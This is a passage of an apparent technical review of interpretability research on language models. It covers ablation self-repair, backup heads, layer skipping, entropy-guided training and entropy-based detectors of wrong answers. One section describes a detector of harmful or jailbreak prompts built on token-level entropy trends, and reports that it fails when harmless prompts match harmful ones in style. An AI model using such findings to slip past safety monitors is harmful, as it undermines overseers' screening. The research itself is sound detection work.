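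They attribute perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair to the final normalisation, which amplifies what remains when a removal shortens the residual vector. If the factor falls from $S$ to $S'$, the change in a logit $z$ is

$$\Delta z=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)z+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D,$$

where $\Delta D$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 10 and a head that adds 0.5 to it. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5. If the ratio is 1.06, removing the head raises the logit by 0.07, although the head was supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda saw increases of this kind with zero ablation.

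They also measured the ratio for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2 per cent of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 on 91 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with a value from other text, on 99 per cent when they used the average, and on 100 per cent when they used zero.

This rescaling is a bigger problem for entropy than for a single logit, because a ratio above 1 lowers the entropy regardless of what the removed component did. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, a ratio of 1.1 lowers the entropy from 0.83 to 0.79 nats. An ablation study of entropy should therefore report the output entropy both with the normalisation factor free to change and with it held at its original value, since the difference between the two is due to rescaling.

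### Backups and counterweights

Removing one component at a time can miss others that serve the same function. GPT-2 Small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads help produce that name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correct name leads the other by an average of 2.57 logits. Removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects of removing each head added together.

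Their method finds such backups by measuring each candidate $u$ twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of components $S$:

$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S)=\mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S})-\mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here, $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits from removing $u$ alone, and $\delta z_{u|S}$ is the change from removing $u$ when $S$ is already gone. $\mathcal{E}$ is the variance of a logit change across the vocabulary, weighted by the model's original probabilities and averaged over the text. A high score means that the component became more important after $S$ was removed. The scores separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score computed from the intact model alone.

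The same design would work for entropy. A researcher could measure how much removing a late block changes the output entropy, then repeat the measurement with an earlier block already removed. If the two results differ, each block's effect on entropy depends on whether the other is present.

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until something removes the main heads. Ahmad and colleagues disagree. They argue that the compensating components are already active in the intact model, where they push against the main signal, and that an ablation only releases this opposition. In their account, the support that component $r$ gives to the correct verdict depends on the dose in a straight line:

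$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true and false statements in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One or two neurons in each model carried slightly more than half of the verdict. When the researchers varied the dose to these neurons, 68 of 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights (negative $\gamma_r$). One late neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from reducing the margin of the correct verdict by 2.1 to increasing it by 3.9. The fitted lines also predicted responses to held-out doses, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

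A component that looks dormant could still be a counterweight. If $\mathrm{own}_r$ is 2 and $\gamma_r$ is −2, the component has no net effect in the intact model and an effect of 2 once the signal is ablated. A backup that switches on after the ablation would produce the same two effects, so only intermediate doses can separate the two explanations. Ahmad and colleagues have the better evidence for the components they tested, but they selected components that write words for truth or falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. Rescaling by the final normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response in their task, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30 per cent, which suggests that the causes of self-repair vary with the setting.

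### Skipping the layers with the largest entropy changes

*Entropy-Lens* tests whether layers that raise or lower entropy matter to a model's answers by skipping layers in two Llama 3.2 models and four Gemma 2 models on MMLU. For each question, it ranks the layers by entropy change and skips between 10 and 50 per cent of them, choosing those with the largest rises, those with the largest falls, or a random selection. It takes the model's answer to be whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability.

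In both Llama models, skipping only the layer with the largest entropy rise reduced accuracy to chance. In three of the Gemma models, skipping layers with large rises did more damage than skipping layers with large falls, but in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B the reverse was true. The researchers conclude that rises are usually more critical than falls, and they leave the cause of the reversal open.

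The random baseline shows that the Llama result isn't just the effect of removing any one layer, but it doesn't control for depth. Llama's logit-lens entropy starts low and then rises to a plateau, so the layer with the largest rise is probably an early one, and early layers can be indispensable for reasons unrelated to the entropy rise.

Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024), in *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, found the same kind of collapse without measuring entropy. They removed single attention and feed-forward blocks from Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, and tested the models on six sets of questions. Removing one of a few very early blocks, which they call cornerstone layers, often reduced accuracy to chance, while removing almost any other block did little harm. In Llama 3 8B, the cornerstone layers were both blocks of the first layer and the feed-forward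 block of the second.

One of these blocks, the first feed-forward block in Llama 3 8B, has a known function that doesn't involve choosing the next token. It writes the very large vector at the first position of the text. Many attention heads in later layers then put most of their weight on that position, a pattern known as an attention sink. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that removing this write stopped attention sinks from forming at any depth. Skipping the whole layer would also remove the write and so change attention throughout the model. The resulting drop in accuracy could have little to do with the number of candidate tokens.

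Removing a layer is not normally so harmful. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) removed increasing fractions of the layers from older models and then fine-tuned them briefly. MMLU accuracy stayed fairly stable up to a threshold and then fell sharply to chance. The threshold was about 20 per cent of the layers in Qwen models, 25 per cent in Phi-2, 35 per cent in Mistral 7B and 45 to 55 per cent in Llama 2. If a model can tolerate the loss of almost half of its layers but not the loss of one early layer, its accuracy evidently depends on which layers are removed. These thresholds also suggest that the *Entropy-Lens* comparison is most informative at the smallest fractions it removes, because at 50 per cent many models would be near chance whichever layers they lost.

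The scoring may also understate the importance of layers that lower entropy. Suppose a layer narrows the prediction from thousands of tokens to the four answer letters. Without it, the letters might have probabilities of only 2, 1, 1 and 0.5 per cent, but the scoring still marks the model correct if the 2 per cent belongs to the right letter. In normal use, the same model would usually output something other than a letter. Counting an answer as correct only when its letter is the top token in the whole vocabulary would detect this damage.

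The layers were chosen separately for each question, which makes a better control possible. If layer 2 has the largest rise on some questions and layer 3 on others, a researcher could skip layer 2 on all of them and compare the loss of accuracy in the two groups. Depth would be the same in both, so a larger loss where layer 2 had the largest rise would be much stronger evidence that the entropy change matters. Gemma-2-2B reverses the usual order while the base version of the same model does not, which hints that depth isn't the whole explanation, but this is one case out of six.

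### Training models without one kind of block

Retraining a model without some of its blocks keeps later blocks from receiving unfamiliar input, because all the remaining blocks are trained together. Ren and Liu (2025) used this method in *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* to test whether attention or feed-forward blocks make a model's output less uncertain.

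They trained small transformers on an artificial language with a known probability distribution. Each sequence has five characters from a vocabulary of five. The first character is chosen uniformly at random, and after that only two characters can follow each prefix, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Each of the last four characters therefore adds 0.50 nats of entropy, so the entropy of a whole sequence should be about $\ln 5+4\times0.50=3.61$ nats. Their sampled training sequences had an entropy of 3.571 nats, which they use as the true value. Because there are only 3,125 possible sequences, they could also calculate the entropy of the distribution each model learned.

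| Model | Blocks kept | Learned entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | All attention | Mostly above 3.571 |
| Mainly attention | All attention, last feed-forward | Close to 3.571 |
| Mainly feed-forward | First attention, all feed-forward | Mostly below 3.571 |
| Full transformer | All | Mostly below 3.571 |

Ren and Liu conclude that feed-forward blocks drive transformers towards low-entropy distributions. An entropy below the true value means the model is more certain than the language warrants. The full transformers also matched the true distribution less closely than LSTMs and GRUs, two older kinds of network, whose entropy stayed near 3.571.

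Model size could explain much of the pattern, because removing blocks makes a model smaller and Ren and Liu found that larger transformers learn lower entropies. With vectors of width $d$, an attention block has about $4d^2$ weights and each feed-forward block in their models has about $8d^2$. A five-layer model has about $20d^2$ weights with attention only, $28d^2$ with mainly attention, $44d^2$ with mainly feed-forward blocks and $60d^2$ in full. The learned entropy falls across the first three variants, but the last two have similar entropies, so size may not explain everything. Ren and Liu tried several widths and depths for each variant, but comparing variants with equal numbers of weights would be a clearer test.

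Even with that control, the experiment would measure the entropy of whole sequences in the final output. It wouldn't show that feed-forward writes lower the entropy from one layer to the next, because an attention block might cause most of the drop in the trained model and still need earlier feed-forward blocks to prepare its input.

### Training a layer chosen by its entropy

Tan and colleagues use their entropy measurements in a training method called Bottom-up Policy Optimization (BuPO). It uses the entropy pattern to pick one layer, briefly trains the prediction read from that layer, and then trains the whole model as usual. The chosen layer, which they call the boundary layer, is the last one where the isolated-write comparison for the feed-forward block is positive. In Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, it is layer 6 of 36.

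The usual training in this case is GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The model writes eight answers to each maths problem, and each answer gets a reward $R_i$ for being correct. The method then computes how much better each answer is than the group's average:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

If two of the eight answers are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

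BuPO's first phase uses the same answers and the same scores, but it applies them to the probabilities read from layer $l$ instead of the model's output:

$$\mathcal{J}=\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho\,\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,0.8,1.2)\,\hat A_i\right)\right],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi^l(o_t)}{\pi^l_{\mathrm{old}}(o_t)}$$

Here, $\pi^l(o_t)$ is the probability that the direct readout at layer $l$ assigns to the token the model generated, and $\pi^l_{\mathrm{old}}(o_t)$ is its value before the update. The clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability by more than 20 per cent at a time. Layers above $l$ don't affect this readout, so the phase trains only the layers up to $l$ and the unembedding. This phase lasts 30 steps for Qwen3-4B and 20 for the other models.

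The table gives average scores on four sets of maths problems, with the layer tested in brackets. The OctoThinker models are based on Llama.

| Model | GRPO alone | BuPO, boundary layer | BuPO, other layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.08 | 58.51 (6) | 57.98 (26), 58.34 (35) |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.23 | 66.36 (6) | 53.56 (21), 60.66 (35) |
| OctoThinker-3B | 18.58 | 19.59 (26) | 6.89 (16), 4.43 (6) |
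| OctoThinker-8B | 24.11 | 27.79 (30) | 4.03 (16), 4.27 (6) |

BuPO beats GRPO in all four models, and it still does when Tan and colleagues repeat the training with three random seeds, with average gains of 3.77, 2.53, 1.95 and 3.62 points. The 1.95-point gain, for OctoThinker-3B, is doubtful because the model's score on the AIME 2025 problems is 3.86 in the repeated runs but 0.42 in the main results. If 3.86 is a misprint for 0.39, the average gain falls to about 1.1 points.

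### Does the choice of layer explain the gain?

In Qwen3-4B, the choice of layer made little difference. Training layer 35 gave 95 per cent of the gain over GRPO that came from training layer 6, the boundary layer, and training layer 26 gave 85 per cent. The gap between layers 6 and 35 is 0.17 points, which is within the variation between random seeds. Tan and colleagues place layer 6 at the end of the exploration stage and layer 35 deep in the convergence stage. If the entropy stages explained the gain, training layer 35 should have worked much less well than training layer 6.

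Tan and colleagues also did almost as well with a simpler method. They ran ordinary GRPO with the learning rate cut to a tenth in all layers above layer 6, and scored 58.12. This method has no internal objective and doesn't use intermediate predictions. Freezing the layers up to layer 6 gave only 55.65, so much of the benefit in Qwen3-4B may come from letting the lower layers learn faster than the upper ones. But in OctoThinker-3B the reduced learning rate scored 17.95, which is worse than GRPO alone, so this explanation doesn't extend to every model.

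The length of the first phase mattered far more than the layer. Extending it from 30 steps to 50 lowered Qwen3-4B's average to 42.11, below the 47.44 it scored before any training, and with 70 steps the average fell to 9.89. This is probably because the upper layers aren't trained during this phase, so the longer it lasts, the less the vectors they receive resemble the ones they learned to process. Tan and colleagues saw the predictions from layer 6 drift away from those of later layers as training continued. The method therefore depends on a setting that GRPO doesn't have, and only a narrow range of values for that setting is useful.

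Layer choice mattered much more in the other models. In Qwen3-8B, training layer 21 or 35 first gave lower scores than GRPO alone, and only layer 6 improved on it. In the OctoThinker models, training either alternative first, layer 6 or layer 16, left scores close to those of the untrained models. This is the best evidence for the entropy rule, but Tan and colleagues' choice of layers limits it. The boundary layer in the OctoThinker models is next to last, so training it involves nearly the whole network. The result shows that starting at a low layer is harmful in these models. Testing two or three layers next to the boundary would show whether the boundary itself matters.

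In all four models, the boundary layer performed best of the three layers tested. A rule with no predictive value would pick the best layer all four times once in 81 attempts, if the researchers had fixed the rule before seeing the results. But Tan and colleagues introduce it partly as a pattern shared by the best-performing layers, so they may have based it partly on these results.

The layer numbers are also inconsistent. The description of the training set-up gives layers 27 and 31 for the OctoThinker models, but the comparison of layers gives 26 and 30 with identical scores. The Qwen layers have the same numbers in both places, so the difference doesn't seem to be just a switch between counting from zero and counting from one. Anyone repeating the experiment should check the code, especially since the rule is supposed to identify one exact layer.

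Layer 6 of Qwen3-4B may also be useful for a reason unrelated to next-token entropy. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that the vector at the first token becomes hundreds of times larger at layer 7. If both papers number the layers the same way, BuPO trains the layers that feed directly into this change. Shi and colleagues also raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's scores on five benchmarks by 0.1 to 0.9 points, without further training, by masking some of the dimensions this vector dominates. Interventions around this depth can evidently help without reference to candidate tokens.

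### What a training gain can prove

A readout can provide a useful training signal without being a valid measurement of the model's uncertainty. Adding the final normalisation to BuPO's readout lowered the average from 58.51 to 56.79 in Qwen3-4B and from 66.36 to 63.96 in Qwen3-8B, slightly worse than GRPO alone. Tan and colleagues take this as support for their definition of internal entropy. But the model always normalises before it predicts a token, so the readout without normalisation gave the better training signal even though it resembles the model's output less. Omitting normalisation may have helped because it lets training make a token more likely simply by lengthening the residual vector, and because it changes the size of each update.

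A stronger experiment would fix the rule in advance, apply it to new models, and compare the boundary layer with its neighbours and with layers chosen by depth or vector length. If training at the boundary layer still gave the best results, the entropy pattern would be a reliable guide to where training helps, but this wouldn't show that the lower layers explore and the upper ones converge. BuPO made the vectors at layer 6 more similar to those at the end of the model, and the layer's own entropy change shifted towards convergence. The trained model no longer has the same split between exploring and converging layers, so its higher scores can't confirm that this split made the original model work.

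To test the labels themselves, a researcher could leave the weights alone and change only the entropy. For example, they could add a vector to the residual stream at layer 6 that widens the prediction read there, and compare its effect with that of a control vector of the same length that leaves the entropy unchanged. If the first vector affected the model's later answers and the control didn't, this would be direct evidence that the model uses the spread of candidates that the readout measures.

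## Detecting wrong answers from block-level entropies

The main practical use of block-level entropies so far is to predict whether an answer is wrong. This only requires the entropies to differ between right and wrong answers, so researchers can test how informative they are without deciding whether a block explores or converges.

TriLens, the detector that Yang and colleagues built, starts with a single forward pass over a question and an answer. It records the entropy of each layer's attention write, feed-forward write and residual stream. A model with $L$ layers gives a vector of $3L$ numbers:

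$$\left(H(a_1),\,H(f_1),\,H(h_1),\,\dots,\,H(a_L),\,H(f_L),\,H(h_L)\right)$$

The vector of entropies has 96 numbers for Llama-3-8B and 126 for Gemma-2-9B. A small classifier, trained on answers labelled right or wrong, turns this vector into one score. Yang and colleagues tried logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the entropies, and a neural network with three hidden layers.

They measured performance by AUROC, another name for the AUC used earlier. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5.

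The tests covered instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on four question-answering sets: HaluEval, SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. Each set had 10,000 examples, half right and half wrong, split 80/20 between training and testing.

TriLens with the neural network had the highest AUROC of seven methods in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set. Its average AUROC was 0.909, compared with 0.788 for ICR Probe, an earlier detector that computes one number per layer from the updates to the residual stream. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where TriLens scored 0.810 and SAPLMA, a classifier trained directly on internal vectors, scored 0.830.

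A detector with an AUROC of 0.91 can still raise many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 80 of the wrong answers would also flag about 130 right ones.

### What the separate writes add

Yang and colleagues also varied which entropies the classifier received. The table gives the average AUROC of logistic regression over the 12 combinations.

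| Entropies used | Numbers per layer | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the layer | 1 | 0.814 |
| Residual stream after the layer and between its two blocks | 2 | 0.833 |
| Residual stream after the layer, and the sum of the two writes | 2 | 0.860 |
| Residual stream after the layer, and each write separately | 3 | 0.878 |

The second row contains almost everything needed to compute the stepwise changes, because each change is the difference between two of these entropies, and logistic regression can form any such difference. Reading the writes separately raises the average by 4.5 points, so the writes contain information about correctness that a linear classifier can't get from the stepwise changes.

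This doesn't make an isolated write a better measure of how a block changes the prediction, and Yang and colleagues caution that the write's readout isn't a standalone next-token prediction.

A classifier might also improve simply because it has more inputs. A control experiment tested this by using three copies of each residual entropy as input. Logistic regression did no better, as expected, since a weighted sum of three copies of a number is just that number times a single weight. The neural network improved by 1.2 points on average.

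In a stricter check, principal component analysis reduced the $3L$ entropies to the $L$ combinations that vary most. The neural network then averaged 0.853, compared with 0.817 for the residual entropies alone and 0.869 for all $3L$ entropies. About 70 per cent of the gain from including the writes therefore remained when the network had the same number of inputs as with the residual entropies alone.

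The 0.869 in this check is four points below the 0.909 in the main results, although Yang and colleagues describe both as following the same protocol. Comparisons within one set of runs are therefore safer than comparisons between sets. In the main set, the residual entropies alone scored 0.868, 8 points above ICR Probe. They account for about two thirds of the 12.1-point gain, and the separate writes account for the rest.

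Adding only the attention entropies to the residual ones raised the average to 0.897, and adding only the feed-forward entropies raised it to 0.893. Yang and colleagues describe the feed-forward entropies as the more useful addition in Llama-3-8B, but in their results this holds for only two of the four question sets.

They also suggest that attention and feed-forward blocks may favour different tokens when an answer is wrong. Entropy can't detect this, so they added the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the distributions from the two blocks' writes at each layer. This raised the average AUROC by only 0.001. The detector's success is therefore little evidence that wrong answers come from a conflict between the two blocks.

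### Depth and transfer

The most informative layer varies widely. The table lists the layer whose residual entropy, used alone, best separated right from wrong answers. Layers are numbered from zero.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 21 | 10 | 1 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 4 | 11 | 2 |
| HotpotQA | 27 | 31 | 40 |
| TriviaQA | 27 | 31 | 40 |

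Yang and colleagues relate the depth of the best layer to whether the model can find the answer in a supplied text or has to recall it. They class HotpotQA with the datasets that supply a text, but its best layer is as late as that of TriviaQA, where the model has to rely on memory. The depth more closely matches whether a dataset came with labeled right and wrong examples. HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0 did, whereas Yang and colleagues prepared the examples for HotpotQA and TriviaQA themselves. The best layer may therefore depend partly on where the wrong answers came from.

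The early-layer results for Gemma-2-9B call for particular caution. In some models, the logit lens mostly returns the current token at such depths, so an entropy difference at layer 1 could reflect the wording of the answers rather than the model's uncertainty about the next token.

When trained on one question set and tested on another, the classifier had an average AUROC of 0.848, compared with 0.907 when the training and test questions came from the same set. ICR Probe averaged 0.738 in the same transfer test. The classifier must therefore use something that the sets have in common. This could be a general sign of error or a shared artefact, such as a tendency for wrong answers to be longer.

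### Supplied answers and the model's own errors

Yang and colleagues supplied the answers in these tests and recorded the entropies as the model processed them. Users want to catch errors that the model makes itself, and those may produce different entropies. The model usually gives its own wrong answers a fairly high probability, but it may give a supplied wrong answer a low one.

Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, show that the usefulness of a simpler signal, output perplexity, can depend heavily on how errors arise and how many passages the model is given. They studied models that answer questions from retrieved passages. When they used a separate prompt to insert a false detail into an answer, perplexity separated edited from faithful answers with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.91. When they gave the models only one passage and looked at naturally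 occurring errors, AUROC fell to 0.285 and 0.200 in two cases they singled out, so unsupported answers tended to have lower perplexity than supported ones. With a second passage, AUROC recovered to about 0.75. The two low figures come from only 100 answers each, and in one case only seven of those were supported.

TriLens measures more than this kind of surprise, because perplexity averaged a score of only 0.63 on Yang and colleagues' examples. But they didn't test whether the additional information also identifies a model's own errors.

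The nearest evidence comes from *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on answers they wrote themselves and included the three model types that Yang and colleagues used. Its classifier received the logit-lens entropy at each layer, along with the rank and probability of the token the model chose. On TriviaQA, it correctly predicted whether an answer was right 75 to 78 per cent of the time for those three models. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct 57 per cent of the time for Qwen2.5-7B, 70 per cent for Llama-3-8B and 74 per cent for Gemma-2-9B, so the improvement was large for Qwen and small for Gemma. Liu and colleagues used fewer training examples than Yang and colleagues, a different classifier and no separate entropies for the writes. Their results show that layer entropies and related measures can help to predict a model's own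 errors, but not how well TriLens would do.

### Cues in the text

A classifier that reads internal vectors can also pick up differences in wording, because the vectors encode the text. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods, though not TriLens. On HaluEval, one classifier trained on internal vectors scored 0.96 when the prompt supplied the answers and 0.62 when the model wrote them. A score based only on word overlap with the reference answer reached 0.98, but a detector in use wouldn't have that answer, so the fall from 0.96 to 0.62 is the better evidence. The prompts in *PARALLAX* contained both a right and a wrong answer, which makes wording cues easier to exploit than when each example contains one answer. The result is a reason to repeat the TriLens experiment with generated answers, but it doesn't show that TriLens's score would fall as far.

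Answer length is another possible sign of error. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer, including in HaluEval. For Mistral-7B, the average length of ten sampled answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.713, compared with 0.732 for the best of five more elaborate methods.

A signal can also depend on output length without appearing to. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted whether Qwen3-8B had solved a maths problem, with an AUROC of 0.807. Removing the effect of output length lowered the AUROC to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

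None of the six baselines that Yang and colleagues tested uses length alone, so their results don't show how much of the TriLens score depends on it. Matching answer lengths would be a practical way to test this. Ansari and Agrahari did so for their edited answers, which lowered the AUROC of a length-only classifier to between 0.50 and 0.53, while that of perplexity stayed between 0.81 and 0.91.

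### Entropy trends in harmful prompts

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for signs of harmful requests in the entropies at a prompt's tokens. They describe this as detecting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, but they didn't check whether the prompts succeeded. At a fixed layer, they measured whether entropy tended to rise or fall from token to token along the prompt, rather than from layer to layer.

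On harmful prompts, entropy tended to fall from token to token in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and to rise in Gemma-7B. The main results come from layer 22 of 32 in Llama, 25 of 36 in Qwen and 19 of 28 in Gemma. The most successful measure was the share of steps between neighbouring tokens at which entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model. Its average AUROC over six pairings of harmful and ordinary prompts was 0.94 in Llama and Qwen and 0.76 in Gemma.

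Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal is strongest at about 50 to 85 per cent of the model's depth and weaker at the last layer. The location is less clear, though, because in Llama the same measure already scored 0.93 at layer 4 and stayed close to that level up to layer 26.

The signal disappeared when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones in style and topic. Average AUROC was 0.35 in Llama and Qwen and 0.44 in Gemma, so the harmless prompts showed the trend more strongly than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the trend reflects how a prompt is composed rather than whether it is harmful. The Llama and Gemma results support this because those versions are base models without safety training, so the trend there can't come from a learned tendency to refuse.

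Prompt length can also affect a trend along the text, and Nikolenko and colleagues leave a comparison with length to future work. Their formula omits the final normalisation, so the trend could also partly reflect changes in the length of the residual vector. Attention entropy, a different quantity, has a similar weakness. *TERM* (2026) finds that the layers where attention entropy separates harmful from harmless prompts depend on both the model and the harmless prompts used for comparison.

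### Predicting an error and explaining it

Even if a detector worked on a model's own errors, with length and style controlled, that wouldn't show that high entropy causes them. For example, an unfamiliar name in a question could make the blocks' outputs less concentrated and also make a wrong answer more likely. The entropy would then predict the error, but lowering it wouldn't supply the missing fact. To show that entropy is a cause, researchers would have to change it and find that this changes whether the answer is right.

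In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared prediction and intervention directly, although they didn't use entropy as a predictor. They had Qwen2.5-7B operate live websites by choosing from a list of available actions, but about a third of its 2,071 actions weren't on the list. A linear classifier on the residual stream at layer 18 predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model wrote anything.

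Changing the blocks was much less successful. The best of many combinations amplified the attention heads at layer 22 and halved the feed-forward writes at layers 22 to 24. It corrected only 8.9 per cent of the invalid actions and made 2.4 per cent of the valid ones invalid. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that many components produce the error together.

Pushing the residual stream along a direction found by a classifier worked better, correcting 85 per cent of the invalid actions and disrupting 7 per cent of the valid ones. But much of the effect disappeared after a minor change to how the prompt listed the actions, so the direction was tied to the prompt's format. Aghzal and colleagues therefore consider their explanation of why the model invents actions only partial, even though they could predict most of the errors and correct them in the original format.
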